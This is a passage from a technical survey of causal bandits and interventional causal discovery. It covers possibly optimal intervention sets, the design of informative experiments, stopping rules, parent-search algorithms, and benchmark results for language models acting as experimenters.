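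These regrets are relative to a player who can see the drunkenness and the lights. Random play in the first casino therefore loses 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 a round, or 150 in total, which is almost exactly what ordinary Thompson sampling lost. Compared with the best single machine, the usual benchmark, Thompson sampling would have had no regret. Most of the improvement comes from recording the inclination, after which a standard contextual bandit does nearly as well as the causal one. The rest comes from the customer data. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) develops this way of combining passive and experimental data.

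The approach requires an inclination that reflects the hidden causes. A doctor's gut feeling about a drug may reflect something about the patient that is missing from the records, but a program that chooses treatments without a doctor has no such feeling to record.

### When setting the direct cause is a mistake

In the casino, the players' natural choices respond to the hidden causes in a way that hurts them, so the learner should reverse those choices. A natural response can also be helpful, and then the learner should leave it alone. Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2024), in *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits*, give an example with three observed binary variables:

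- X1 = a fair coin flip
- X2 = X1 xor U
- Y = X2 xor U

Here X1 affects X2, X2 affects the reward Y, and U, a hidden fair coin flip, affects both X2 and Y. "Xor" (exclusive or) gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same.

| U | Y after do(X1 = 1) | Y after do(X2 = 0) | Y after do(X2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

X2 is the only parent of the reward, yet setting it gives 0.5, while setting its ancestor X1 to 1 gives 1. This is because X2 normally responds to U in a way that exactly cancels U's own effect on the reward, and setting X2 removes that response while setting X1 preserves it. Similarly, a farm hand might open the irrigation valve wider on plots that feel dry, although nobody records the dryness. The farmer may then do better by giving him a target than by setting the valve to a fixed position herself.

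Setting both variables also gives 0.5, because X1 has no effect once X2 is fixed. A learner that sets everything it can will therefore never find the best action. If the learner could see the value X2 was about to take, as the casino learner sees the player's inclination, it could work out U from X1 and X2 and then choose X2 to get a reward of 1.

In *Structural Causal Bandits*, Lee and Bareinboim (2018) simulated a noisy version of this problem. After 1,000 rounds, a Thompson sampling learner that always set both variables had a regret of 272, compared with 16 for one that set a single variable at a time.

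It is natural to think that a learner should always intervene on the parents of the reward. Lee and Bareinboim prove that this is right if no hidden common cause links the reward to any of its ancestors, the variables that affect it directly or indirectly. Causal sufficiency guarantees this condition. Any intervention a leads the parents to take some configuration z with probability P(z | do(a)). Without such a hidden cause, the expected reward for a given z is the same however z came about, so

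E[Y | do(a)] = Σ_z P(z | do(a))·E[Y | do(z)] ≤ max over z of E[Y | do(z)].

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so no intervention can beat the best setting of the parents. The equality fails in the exclusive-or example. After do(X1 = 1), the reward is 1 whenever X2 happens to equal 1, but do(X2 = 1) gives an expected reward of only 0.5. C-UCB, which scores each configuration of the parents, relies on the same equality, so it also loses its guarantee here.

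### Possibly optimal intervention sets

If intervening on the parents is not always best, a learner might have to try intervening on every combination of variables. Lee and Bareinboim show how to avoid most of this work when the learner knows the causal graph, including which pairs of variables share a hidden common cause. The learner does not need to know how strong any effect is.

The first step is to remove redundant sets of variables. A set is a minimal intervention set if no smaller subset gives the same expected reward in every model that fits the graph. In the exclusive-or example, {X1, X2} is not minimal, because setting X2 alone always has the same effect.

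A minimal set is a possibly optimal intervention set, or POMIS, if its best setting gives a higher expected reward than the best setting of any other minimal set in at least one model that fits the graph. Doing nothing counts as intervening on the empty set. Whatever the true model is, at least one POMIS includes a best action, so the learner can ignore all other sets.

To find the POMISs, the learner chooses a set of variables to test and follows these steps.

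1. Delete all arrows and hidden links into the variables in the set, and drop any variable that no longer affects the reward.
2. Start a "territory" that contains only the reward.
3. Add every variable that shares a hidden common cause with a member of the territory, and every variable that a member affects. Repeat until nothing changes.
4. List the variables outside the territory that have an arrow into it. These form its border.

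The set is a POMIS exactly when the border is the set itself.

*Structural Causal Bandits with Non-manipulable Variables* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) uses a graph with three variables, A, B and C, and a reward Y. A and B each affect C, and A and C each affect Y. One hidden common cause links A and B, and another links B and Y. If A, B and C are binary, the learner can leave each variable alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which gives 3³ = 27 arms.

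Suppose the learner sets no variables. The territory starts with Y. B joins because it shares a hidden cause with Y, A joins because it shares the other hidden cause with B, and C joins because there is an arrow from B to C. The territory now contains every variable, so the border is empty and doing nothing is a POMIS.

| Variables the learner sets | Territory | Border | POMIS? |
|---|---|---|---|
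| None | A, B, C, Y | None | Yes |
| A | B, C, Y | A | Yes |
| B | Y | A, C | No |
| C | Y | A, C | No |
| A and C | Y | A, C | Yes |

The other three combinations also have the border {A, C}, so they are not POMISs. The row for B shows why the method works. Setting B removes both hidden links, so the reward no longer shares a hidden cause with its remaining ancestors. The theorem about parents then applies, so setting A and C is at least as good as setting B.

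Removing redundant sets reduces the 27 arms to 15. Keeping only the POMISs leaves seven: one for doing nothing, two for A, and four for A and C together.

The savings are larger on a graph with five variables and a reward, which Lee and Bareinboim used for simulations in the first of these papers. The table shows the results for Thompson sampling after 10,000 rounds, averaged over 300 runs.

| Interventions the learner considers | Arms | Cumulative regret | Chance of choosing a best arm at the end |
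|---|---|---|---|
| Any combination of variables | 243 | 1,469 | 85% |
| All five variables at once | 32 | 2,785 | 0% |
| Minimal sets | 75 | 472 | 97% |
| POMISs | 16 | 91 | 99% |

Restricting the learner to possibly-optimal minimal intervention sets (POMISs) reduced regret by a factor of 16 and the number of suboptimal arms by roughly the same factor. The learner that set all five variables had few arms to explore, but it did worst because the best action sets only two of them.

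Later work builds on these sets. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) restricts exploration to them, *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* adds context that can change which action is best, and *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) extends the sets to several rewards.

### Variables that nobody can set

A doctor cannot change a patient's age, and can lower cholesterol only indirectly, for instance through diet. When the learner cannot set some variables, it is not enough to find the POMISs and discard any that contain such a variable. In the four-variable graph, if the learner cannot set A, this would leave only the empty set, and the learner would never intervene.

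Lee and Bareinboim show that this can be a mistake. Crossing out sets works for minimal intervention sets but not for POMISs, because an intervention that was never worth trying may become the best one available. The learner should instead redraw the graph without the variables it cannot set, and then find the POMISs in the new graph. Redrawing follows two rules:

- If one variable affects another only through removed variables, draw an arrow between them.
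- If a removed or hidden variable affects two remaining variables, directly or through removed ones, draw a hidden link between them.

When A is removed, C and Y gain a hidden link because A affects both. B and C also gain one because the hidden cause that B shares with A affects C through A. The result is a chain from B to C to Y, with a hidden link between every pair. Its POMISs are the empty set, {B} and {C}, which give five of the nine possible arms.

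In the model that Lee and Bareinboim simulated on this graph, the expected rewards, calculated from its equations, are as follows.

| Best setting of | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 |
| C | 0.525 |
| B | 0.5625 |
| A and C, if A could be set | 0.625 |

B was not worth setting when A was available, but it is the best choice when A is not.

The learner can still observe A, and this helps it share information between arms despite the hidden causes. For example, it can estimate the effect of setting C from rounds in which it did nothing:

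P(y | do(c)) = Σ P(y | a, b, c)·P(a, b), summed over all values of a and b.

This is the same kind of averaging that let the farmer recover the effect of irrigation from records that included the weather. Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm searches for such formulas and weights the resulting estimates to minimise their combined variance. After 10,000 rounds of Thompson sampling, mean regret over 1,000 runs was 183 with all nine arms and 94 with the five from the POMISs. Sharing data between those five reduced it to 50.

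### What can go wrong with pruning

This all depends on having the right graph. If the learner in the exclusive-or example overlooks the hidden cause, the only POMIS it finds is {X2}. It will then lose 0.5 a round, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, and more rounds will not help because it never intervenes on X1. A learner with no graph would have nine arms to test and would soon find the best one.

Elahi and colleagues prove that overlooking any hidden common cause between the reward and one of its ancestors removes at least one POMIS. The learner's regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds in some model that fits the true graph. Some other hidden common causes can be overlooked without losing any POMISs. In their example with three variables and a reward, the true graph has five POMISs. Leaving out one hidden link to the reward loses two of them, while leaving out a particular link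 between two other variables loses none. A learner may therefore need to discover only part of an unknown graph. However, in *Towards Structural Causal Bandits with Non-Manipulable Variables and Unknown Causal Structure*, Skylitsis and Hulsman found that a learner performs worse when it misses key dependencies.

Adding a hidden link that does not exist is safer than omitting a real one. A model without a hidden cause is a special case of a model with one, so pruning always keeps at least one best action, but the learner may have many more arms to explore.

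A learner that assumes hidden common causes everywhere won't miss the best action, but its graph may not narrow the choice of interventions at all. Suppose the reward has n parents with no arrows between them, and each shares a hidden common cause with the reward. If the learner sets some of the parents, the others join the territory and the ones it set form the border. Every subset of the parents is therefore a POMIS. With ten binary parents, this gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 arms, and the graph rules out none of them. Without hidden common causes, the learner would set all ten parents at once and have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arms.

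The definition is also cautious in that a set stays on the list if it is best in even one model, however contrived. Lee and Bareinboim note that when hidden causes have only weak effects, the results may look as if there were no hidden causes. The parents of the reward are always a POMIS, and they may often be the best choice in practice. The graph alone cannot show this because it doesn't include the strength of effects.

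### Interventions that depend on what the learner sees

A POMIS specifies which variables to fix, but the best rule in the casino depended on what the learner saw first. A conditional intervention sets a variable to a value that depends on other observed variables, as when a farmer irrigates only if the weather is warm. In *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits*, Simoes, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2025) work out which variables are worth targeting this way. They assume that there are no hidden common causes, that the learner can intervene on only one variable per round, and that it sees all of that variable's ancestors before intervening.

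If the learner could set several variables at once, it could set all the parents of the reward. When it can set only one, a more distant variable may be better than any single parent. On the farm where clouds drive both temperature and moisture, suppose that wind affects only the clouds. If the farmer could control any one variable, temperature and moisture would be worth considering because each affects yield directly, and cloud cover because changing it alters both. Wind would not be worth considering, since she could produce any effect it has on the crop by controlling the clouds.

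In general, a variable is worth targeting if it is a parent of the reward or can reach two different parents of the reward along paths that share only their starting point. Simoes and colleagues prove that these variables form the smallest set guaranteed to include the best target.

The algorithm finds this set by working backwards from the reward. It labels each parent of the reward with that parent's name. For each earlier variable, it looks at the labels of the variable's children, ignoring children that do not lead to the reward. If the labels are all the same, the variable takes that label and is left out of the set. If they differ, the variable is labelled with its own name and joins the set. In the example, cloud cover has children labelled "temperature" and "moisture", so it joins the set. The only label among wind's children is "cloud cover", so wind is left out. The running time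 grows in proportion to the number of variables and arrows.

Simoes and colleagues also describe a doctor who can treat a patient's weight, blood pressure or renal blood flow in one of three weeks and wants the best kidney function at the end. In their graph, the only targets worth considering are weight at three different times and renal blood flow at one, so blood pressure is never worth targeting.

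The algorithm rules out more candidates when the variables have fewer connections. In random graphs with 500 variables, it kept on average 17% of the reward's ancestors when each variable had about two connections, but 77% when each had about eleven. In some of the largest graphs based on real systems, it removed more than 90% of the candidates. A UCB learner also found good targets faster with the smaller set in all four real-world models tested.

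As with POMISs, missing arrows can remove the best target from the set, while extra arrows only make the set larger. If the learner has several candidate graphs, it can run the algorithm on each and keep every variable that any run returns. But this does not help if all the graphs omit a hidden common cause. In the exclusive-or example, X2 is the reward's only parent, so the algorithm would keep X2 and discard X1. No rule for setting X2 based on X1 can earn more than 0.5, because X1 contains no information about U. Simoes and colleagues give a graph of this shape as a case their method cannot handle, and leave hidden common causes to future work.

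## Designing interventions to reveal the causal graph

The algorithms described so far rely on a causal graph, and some of them lose reward in every round if the graph omits a hidden common cause. A learner without a graph has to find one, which is simplest when it has no other goal. Suppose a soil scientist takes over part of the farm. She measures the acidity, microbes and nitrogen in each plot, and wants to know which of the three affect which. She doesn't live off the harvest, so she loses nothing if an experiment ruins the crop.

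### Graphs that passive data cannot tell apart

Her records show that acidity and nitrogen are correlated. Among plots with the same number of microbes, however, the correlation disappears. Three graphs would produce this pattern:

- acidity → microbes → nitrogen
- acidity ← microbes ← nitrogen
- acidity ← microbes → nitrogen

In each graph, acidity and nitrogen are associated only through the microbes, so the association disappears among plots with equal numbers of microbes. The three graphs form a Markov equivalence class, a set of causal graphs that imply the same independence relations. She therefore cannot tell them apart by observation alone, however many records she collects.

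The graph acidity → microbes ← nitrogen is not in this class because it implies that acidity and nitrogen are unrelated overall but correlated among plots with equal numbers of microbes. For example, if both increase the number of microbes, a plot with many microbes and little nitrogen is probably acidic.

Assumptions about the equations can sometimes identify the graph without experiments. Toth, Lorch and colleagues warn in *Active Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022) that such assumptions are often hard to check, and a false one can lead to the wrong graph. Interventions provide more direct evidence. If the scientist could measure every response without error, she would see the following.

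| True graph | She changes the microbes | She changes the acidity |
|---|---|---|
| Acidity → microbes → nitrogen | Only nitrogen responds | Microbes and nitrogen respond |
| Acidity ← microbes ← nitrogen | Only acidity responds | Nothing responds |
| Acidity ← microbes → nitrogen | Both respond | Nothing responds |

If she considers the three graphs equally likely, her uncertainty (entropy) is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. Changing the microbes gives a different result under each graph, so it removes all 1.58 bits. Changing the acidity has a two-in-three chance of leaving her with two graphs, which is one bit of uncertainty. Its expected reduction in entropy, called the information gain, is 1.58 − (2/3) × 1 = 0.92 bits.

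### How many experiments a graph can require

One experiment was enough here, but larger graphs can require many. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2005) gives the number of experiments needed to identify any graph on N variables. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are always enough and in the worst case necessary. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, the worst case is log₂ N, rounded down, plus one.

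The proof considers each pair of variables separately. Randomising acidity while leaving the microbes alone can reveal an arrow from acidity to microbes. If no such arrow appears, there may still be an arrow from microbes to acidity, which this experiment would miss because randomising acidity cuts it off from its usual causes. The scientist therefore needs a second test, either randomising the microbes instead or leaving both variables alone and checking whether they are associated. An experiment that randomises both cannot show whether there is an arrow between them.

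The scientist can test many pairs at once by numbering the variables in binary and, in experiment k, randomising every variable whose kth digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in some digit, so some experiment randomises one variable of the pair and not the other. Eight variables use the three-digit numbers 000 to 111, so they need three experiments. But all three experiments randomise variable 111, so the scientist also needs a round of passive observation to complete the tests for its pairs, for a total of four rounds. With seven variables, she can leave the number 111 unused, and three experiments are enough.

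The savings grow with the number of variables. For 64 variables, the worst case is 63 experiments if each randomises a single variable, 19 if each can randomise up to eight, and seven if there is no limit.

These counts are a poor guide to how much data the scientist needs. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that every experiment reveals the true independence relations, as if the sample were unlimited, so one experiment might require twenty plots or twenty thousand. They also assume that there are no hidden common causes, feedback loops or sample selection bias. For graphs with hidden common causes, they conjecture that N single-variable experiments are always enough, or 2 log₂ N if the experimenter can randomise many variables at once.

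The worst case is also pessimistic, because it occurs when every pair of variables is linked and the experimenter happens to pick the variables in the least helpful order. The soil scientist needed one experiment instead of two because her records had already ruled out all but three of the 25 possible graphs on three variables.

### Choosing the next experiment

An experimenter can often do much better than the worst case by choosing each experiment in light of earlier results. Agrawal, Squires and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *ABCD-Strategy* with a chain of variables, each linked to the next, where passive data have revealed everything except the directions of the arrows. If the chain has 15 variables, the equivalence class has 15 graphs, one for each variable that could be the source from which all the arrows lead away. Intervening on variable 8 shows whether the source is variable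 8 itself or lies to its left or right, which leaves at most seven candidates. Intervening in the middle of those leaves at most three, and a third intervention always identifies the source, compared with a worst case of 14 interventions for 15 variables.

With noisy data, an experiment usually makes some graphs less likely without ruling them out. Suppose the soil scientist changes the microbes, and each of her two readings (whether acidity responded and whether nitrogen did) is correct with probability 0.9. Both appear to respond. The third graph in her list predicts this with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and each of the others with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If she started with even odds, she now gives the third graph a probability of

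0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 82%.

Her uncertainty has fallen from 1.58 bits to 0.87. If she repeats the experiment and gets the same result, the probability rises to 98%.

Bayesian experimental design does this calculation in advance for every result that might occur. For each possible experiment a, it computes the information gain

H(G | D) − E[H(G | D, y)],

where H is entropy, G the unknown graph, D the data so far and y the result of the experiment. The average is over the results that the learner's current beliefs predict. The learner runs the experiment with the largest gain, updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation.

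The difficulty is that ten variables already allow more than 10¹⁸ graphs, so a computer cannot consider them all. ABCD uses a sample of plausible graphs instead:

1. Resample the data many times, fit a graph to each resampled dataset, and weight each graph by how well it explains the original data.
2. Estimate the effect sizes in each graph, and use them to simulate the results of every available intervention.
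3. For each simulated result, update the weights of the graphs and calculate the entropy that remains.
4. Add the intervention with the largest average fall in entropy to the next batch, and repeat until the batch is full.

If the goal is to learn the whole graph, a batch chosen this way has at least 63% of the estimated information gain of the best possible batch. The guarantee applies to the estimate, which can be poor if none of the sampled graphs is close to the true graph.

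ABCD can choose the same intervention twice, unlike rules that count how many arrows an intervention would orient. A repeat would be useless with unlimited data, but it may be the best choice with noisy data, as in the soil scientist's case. Agrawal and colleagues also show that one earlier rule can keep choosing the same interventions forever and never identify the graph.

In tests on 50 chains of 11 variables, with only 30 samples each, ABCD reduced uncertainty substantially in every run, while the typical run with random interventions barely reduced it. Results on simulated gene data, with two samples per intervention, varied widely, although ABCD did better than random choice for several central genes.

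ABCD chooses which variable to set but not its value, which can matter a great deal. If microbes die only in very acidic soil, a small change in acidity will show no effect, whichever graph is right. *Interventions, Where and How?* (Tigas, Annadani and colleagues, 2022) introduces CBED, a method that chooses both the variable and its value. It favours experiments for which the plausible models predict different results, provided the differences are large compared with the noise.

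For each variable, CBED uses a form of UCB to search for the most informative value. It scores each value by its estimated information gain plus a bonus for values it has not yet evaluated, and each "pull" is a calculation. In tests with 50 variables and nonlinear effects, this worked better than always setting variables to zero. Picking values at random from the passive data worked worse than using zero, perhaps because the learner already had data on how the system behaved at common values.

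### Asking one question instead of learning the whole graph

Often an experimenter needs only part of the graph. Suppose the experimenter only needs to know whether variable 1 affects variable 15 in the chain of 15 variables. It does only if variable 1 is the source, since otherwise the arrow between variables 1 and 2 points towards variable 1. If all 15 graphs are equally likely and the results are noise-free, the information gains are as follows.

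| Intervention | Information about the graph | Information about the question |
|---|---|---|
| Variable 8 | 1.29 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Variable 1 | 0.35 bits | 0.35 bits |

To identify the whole graph, a learner should start by setting variable 8 and may need three experiments. It can answer the question in one experiment by setting variable 1, although this usually leaves 14 possible graphs.

ABCD can choose experiments to learn a particular feature of the graph, such as which genes are downstream of a given gene. Toth and colleagues extend this to any question that can be answered with a causal model, including the size of an effect. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over entire models, with their graphs, equations and noise levels, and uses it to calculate how much each experiment would reduce uncertainty about the answer. Uncertainty about the rest of the model matters only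 to the extent that it affects that answer.

In one set of simulations, a learner had to estimate how setting one variable to values between 2 and 5 would affect another. It was not given the causal graph and began with five passive observations. Over 30 runs, experiments chosen to answer this question led to more accurate estimates than experiments chosen to learn the graph or the whole model. When the learner could not set the first variable and had to infer its effect from interventions on other variables, the advantage remained after ten or more experiments.

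When the learner could set every variable, choosing interventions to learn the whole model came second. Toth and colleagues consider this a reasonable choice for an experimenter who does not yet know what question will matter. In another of their tests, with 20 variables, random interventions also did quite well, as long as the values were random too. Earlier work commonly compared against setting a random variable to zero each time, which is a weaker test of whether careful design is worthwhile.

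Their method plans only one experiment ahead. This can be a mistake when two experiments are useful together but not separately. Suppose the scientist knows that acidity affects nitrogen only through the microbes, and wants to know whether it raises or lowers nitrogen. Each of the two arrows is equally likely to be positive or negative, and each experiment can measure only one of them. Measuring one arrow gives her no information about the overall direction, so a one-step rule assigns both experiments zero value, even though doing both would answer the question.

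In *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning*, Zhang, Dong and Huan (2025) plan the whole sequence of experiments at once. They train a neural network on many simulated causal models to choose the experiments most informative about the question by the end of the sequence. The trained network then chooses each real experiment almost instantly, without recomputing a distribution over models.

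In one example, a linear model with six variables and a known graph, the question is what setting the third variable to 10 would do to the fifth and sixth. A design for estimating all the effect sizes favours interventions on the first and second variables, while a design for answering the question favours the third and second. The first design gave more information about the model but substantially worse answers to the question. On simulated *E. coli* gene networks with an unknown graph, the question-focused design was no better than the alternatives for about three rounds, then did much better.

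Those results come from four random seeds, and the simulated systems resembled those used for training. Zhang and colleagues found that performance declined gradually when the noise or the assumed range of models was somewhat wrong, but they acknowledge that a large mismatch remains a limitation. Both question-focused methods also assume no hidden common causes.

### Knowing when to stop

Most of these designs start with a fixed budget and aim to learn as much as possible from it. An experimenter might prefer to fix the acceptable chance of error and stop as soon as the data meet that standard. *FOCUS* (Xu and Zhang, September 2026) does this for linear models with normally distributed noise. The learner starts with no data. In each round it either observes passively or sets one variable, and gets one sample. It must stop with the correct graph and every effect size accurate to within ε,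 with at most a δ probability of failure.

How long this takes depends on how quickly the learner can rule out the wrong models. For any wrong model, each action provides a certain amount of evidence per round, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the results predicted by the true model and by the wrong one. If the learner takes action a in a share w_a of its rounds, its information rate is

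C = max over w of min over wrong models of Σ_a w_a·KL_a.

The inner minimum picks out the wrong model that is hardest to reject, and the outer maximum finds the mix of actions that collects evidence against it fastest.

For example, suppose there are only two wrong models. Each round of action 1 provides 0.10 units of evidence against only the first, and each round of action 2 provides 0.05 units against only the second. If the learner splits its rounds evenly, the average rates are 0.05 and 0.025, so the second model limits how quickly it can rule out both. The learner should instead take action 2, the weaker experiment, twice as often as action 1. Both rates are then 0.033, which is the best it can do.

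Xu and Zhang prove that no algorithm that meets the standard on every model can stop, on average, before round

(1 − 2δ)·log((1 − δ)/δ) / C,

where C counts a model as wrong if its graph is wrong or one of its effect sizes is off by at least 2ε. In the example, this is about 80 rounds for a 5% chance of error. The even split would need at least 106. Reducing the chance of error to 0.5% raises the minimum from 80 to about 157, so making errors ten times rarer only doubles the number of rounds.

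The learner must also decide what values to set variables to. In these linear models, the evidence from setting a variable to u has the form c + q·u²/2, where c and q depend on the two models being compared and q is never negative. This curve bends upwards, so switching between the highest and lowest permitted values is always at least as informative as using a value in between. Each variable therefore needs only two settings, and a learner with p variables has 2p + 1 actions, including passive observation. This result depends on linearity, and in the nonlinear models that Tigas and colleagues study, the most informative value may lie in the middle of the range.

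The best mix of actions depends on the true model, which the learner doesn't know, so FOCUS uses its current best estimate instead. Each round, it finds the alternative model that is hardest to distinguish from that estimate and shifts its mix towards actions that would separate the two. It also tries every action from time to time in case the estimate is wrong. It stops when it has enough evidence against all the alternatives.

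The expected number of rounds grows with log(1/δ), as in the lower bound, but with a larger constant, so FOCUS may need several times the theoretical minimum. It also requires the weakest possible effect of an arrow to be specified in advance, because otherwise no finite amount of data could distinguish a missing arrow from an extremely weak one.

Xu and Zhang ran 1,000 simulations in each of five settings, with five to seven variables. FOCUS was slightly slower at first than random choice, CBED and another adaptive method. But in the six-variable setting they report in detail, it soon overtook all three in estimating both the graph and the effect sizes. The estimated graph was often correct well before the effect sizes were accurate. A learner that needs only the graph can therefore stop earlier than one that must also predict how much an intervention will change the outcome.

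### Language models as experimenters

A language model could in principle read the data, choose interventions and draw the graph without a specialised algorithm. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tested this in September 2026 with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each problem had four to seven variables with linear effects and no hidden common causes. The model received 15 to 50 passive observations and could make a few interventions, each returning 10 to 25 samples.

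The models were compared with two baselines. The first, a classical method, starts with the PC algorithm, which uses independence tests to find the links and any directions that can be inferred from passive data. The method then repeatedly intervenes on the variable with the most undirected links and draws an arrow from it to each neighbour whose average shifts. The second baseline draws graphs at random without using the data.

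The main score, directed F1, combines precision (the share of submitted arrows that are correct) with recall (the share of true arrows that were found). An arrow that points the wrong way counts as an error.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Directed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC with interventions | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% |
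| Random graphs | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% |

The random graphs score so well because the true graphs contain many arrows, so some random arrows match by chance. Their score fell to 16.9% on sparser graphs. Even so, the arrows Sonnet drew were no more likely to be correct than random ones. Sonnet did better than PC, the classical method, at the two levels with the fewest samples, where PC's independence tests are least reliable.

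Sonnet scored 36.1% with passive data alone and 31.7% when it could also intervene, whereas the PC algorithm rose from 13.6% to 42.7%. When the models could intervene, giving them tools for correlation and independence tests lowered their scores, partly because they ran more of these tests and intervened less.

These results are weak evidence about what language models can do now. Deb and colleagues tested only eight problems at each of six levels, with one prompt design per setting. The models also could not write code, which would have let them run PC themselves. Current models routinely work this way.

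A language model can also learn to experiment through training. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to choose interventions for a learner that already knows the graph and must estimate the equations. At each step, the language model proposes four interventions, and the system scores them mainly by how much each would improve a copy of the learner. The system then trains the language model to prefer the best proposal over the worst.

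On a problem with five variables, ACE reached a median error of 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a Bayesian design that was also given the graph. ACE made 99.8% of its interventions on the two parents of one variable. This makes sense, because the learner has to vary a variable's causes to find out how the variable responds to them, and setting the variable itself would remove their effect on it.

With 30 variables, the lowest error ACE reached during training averaged 1.95, compared with about 5.8 for simple rules such as random choice. By the end of training, ACE's error had risen to an average of 4.13, with large differences between the three runs. The comparison also favors ACE because scoring its four proposed interventions requires data from the real environment, but the budget counts only the one it chooses. Cooper and Velasquez reply that the simple rules had stopped improving, so more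 data would not have helped them. In a laboratory, though, someone would still have to run those extra experiments during training.

### The reward these designs ignore

All these designs count the experiments or samples needed to learn, but not the effect on the crop. The endpoint result for FOCUS favours the highest and lowest permitted doses because they are the most informative, even if a moderate dose would be much better for the patient. Xu and Zhang mention that a clinical trial that runs too long may expose more patients to inferior treatments. Their method therefore tries to minimise the number of rounds, but it counts a harmful round the same as a harmless one.

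Suppose the soil scientist returns the land to the farmer, who lives off the harvest. Changing the microbes means sterilising the soil, which loses half a harvest, while changing acidity or nitrogen loses a twentieth each. If the results are free of noise, the farmer can change the acidity first, and change the nitrogen only if nothing responds. This plan always identifies the graph. It takes 1.67 experiments and loses 0.083 of a harvest on average, a sixth of the loss from sterilising. A method that weighed information against reward could find this plan, but a rule that maximises information gain would sterilise the soil, because that has an expected gain of 1.58 bits, compared with 0.92 for changing the acidity.

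## How much of an unknown graph must be learned

Under the cheaper plan, the farmer still has to learn every arrow between acidity, microbes and nitrogen, but she may not need them all if she only wants good harvests. If there are no hidden common causes, the best action is to set the variables that directly affect the reward (its parents in the graph), so she could look for those and ignore how the other variables affect one another.

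In a causal bandit with an unknown graph, the learner knows which variables it can observe and set, but not which ones affect which others. Many algorithms first search for the variables that matter, then run a standard bandit algorithm such as UCB, intervening only on those variables. The total regret is the regret from the search plus the regret from this smaller bandit problem.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that a round of searching loses at most 1. If the search takes D rounds and reduces the number of arms from A to a, the worst-case regret is roughly D + √(aT), ignoring constants and logarithms. Treating every intervention as a separate arm gives √(AT). The two-stage learner has the better guarantee when

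T > (D / (√A − √a))².

With 100 binary variables and one intervention at a time, there are 200 arms. If the reward has a single parent, finding it leaves only two arms to compare. A 1,000-round search for the parent becomes worthwhile after about 6,200 rounds and a 5,000-round search after about 154,000, so a search five times as long requires a horizon about 25 times as long.

The search can also end with the wrong variable, and the learner may then lose reward in every later round. Over 154,000 rounds, a 5% chance of this could add 7,700 to the expected regret, which is more than the search added. Lowering the chance of error δ takes fairly few extra samples, though, since the number needed again grows only with log(1/δ).

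### Searching a tree

*Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph Structure* (Lu, Meisami and Tewari, 2021) introduced a two-stage algorithm, CN-UCB (central node UCB). It assumes that the reward has one parent, and that passive data have already revealed which variables are linked and as many of the links' directions as such data can. In the simplest case the graph is a tree, in which all arrows lead away from one root and every other variable has exactly one parent. Passive data then reveal the links but none of the directions.

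If setting a variable X changes the average reward, the reward's parent is X or a variable downstream of it. Otherwise, the learner can rule out all of those variables. The learner also sees which of X's neighbours change, which shows the direction of the links between them and X. Because no variable has two parents, this also settles the direction of every link further downstream.

CN-UCB chooses a variable near the middle of the tree, so that no branch leading away from it contains more than half of the remaining candidates. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the learner first sets X2 and the reward does not change, which rules out X2 and its descendants. It then sets X3 and the reward changes, which rules out X1, because X1 is upstream of X3. Next it sets X3's two children, X6 and X7, and only setting X7 changes the reward. X7 is therefore the reward's parent, and the learner runs UCB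 on its values.

The search sets at most about (2 + d)·log₂ N variables, where N is the number of variables and d is the largest number of links any variable has. For 100 variables and d = 3, this is about 33. But rewards are noisy, so the learner must try each setting many times. For binary variables, a smallest effect of 0.2 and a 5% chance of error, the formula in the paper requires about 8,300 pulls of each setting, or 560,000 rounds in total. If we treat the bounds in the proof as exact, CN-UCB overtakes a standard bandit only after about 100 million rounds.

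These bounds are loose, so the real break-even point may come much sooner. Still, the search is long mainly because weak effects are hard to detect, not because there are many variables. Halving the smallest effect makes the search four times as long, while going from 100 variables to 10,000 makes it less than three times as long.

The learner may also have to test nearly every variable if one variable in the tree is linked to all the others, because d is then N − 1. Lu and colleagues extend CN-UCB to forests, which it searches one tree at a time, and to some graphs with clusters of variables that are all linked to each other. In a clustered graph, CN-UCB finds a cluster that contains the parent, then runs UCB on all the variables in that cluster.

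The method assumes that each variable has at least a certain effect on its children, and that each ancestor of the reward changes the average reward by at least a certain amount. Lu and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary. If either can fail, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order √(NkT), where k is the number of values per variable. A standard bandit algorithm on all Nk arms already achieves this, up to logarithmic factors.

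An arrow with almost no effect provides almost no information. In a graph of very weak arrows, a learner has to try the variables one by one, much as it would if they were all unconnected. A causal graph therefore gives an advantage over a standard bandit only if its effects are strong enough to detect.

### Searching without a starting graph

CN-UCB must be given the links before it starts. *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning* (Konobeev, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) removes this requirement with an algorithm called RAPS (randomised parent search). When the reward has at most one parent, RAPS works as follows.

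1. Start with every variable as a candidate.
2. Pick a candidate at random and set it to each of its values. Record which other variables change, since these are its descendants, and whether the reward changes.
3. If the reward does not change, remove the variable and its descendants from the candidates.
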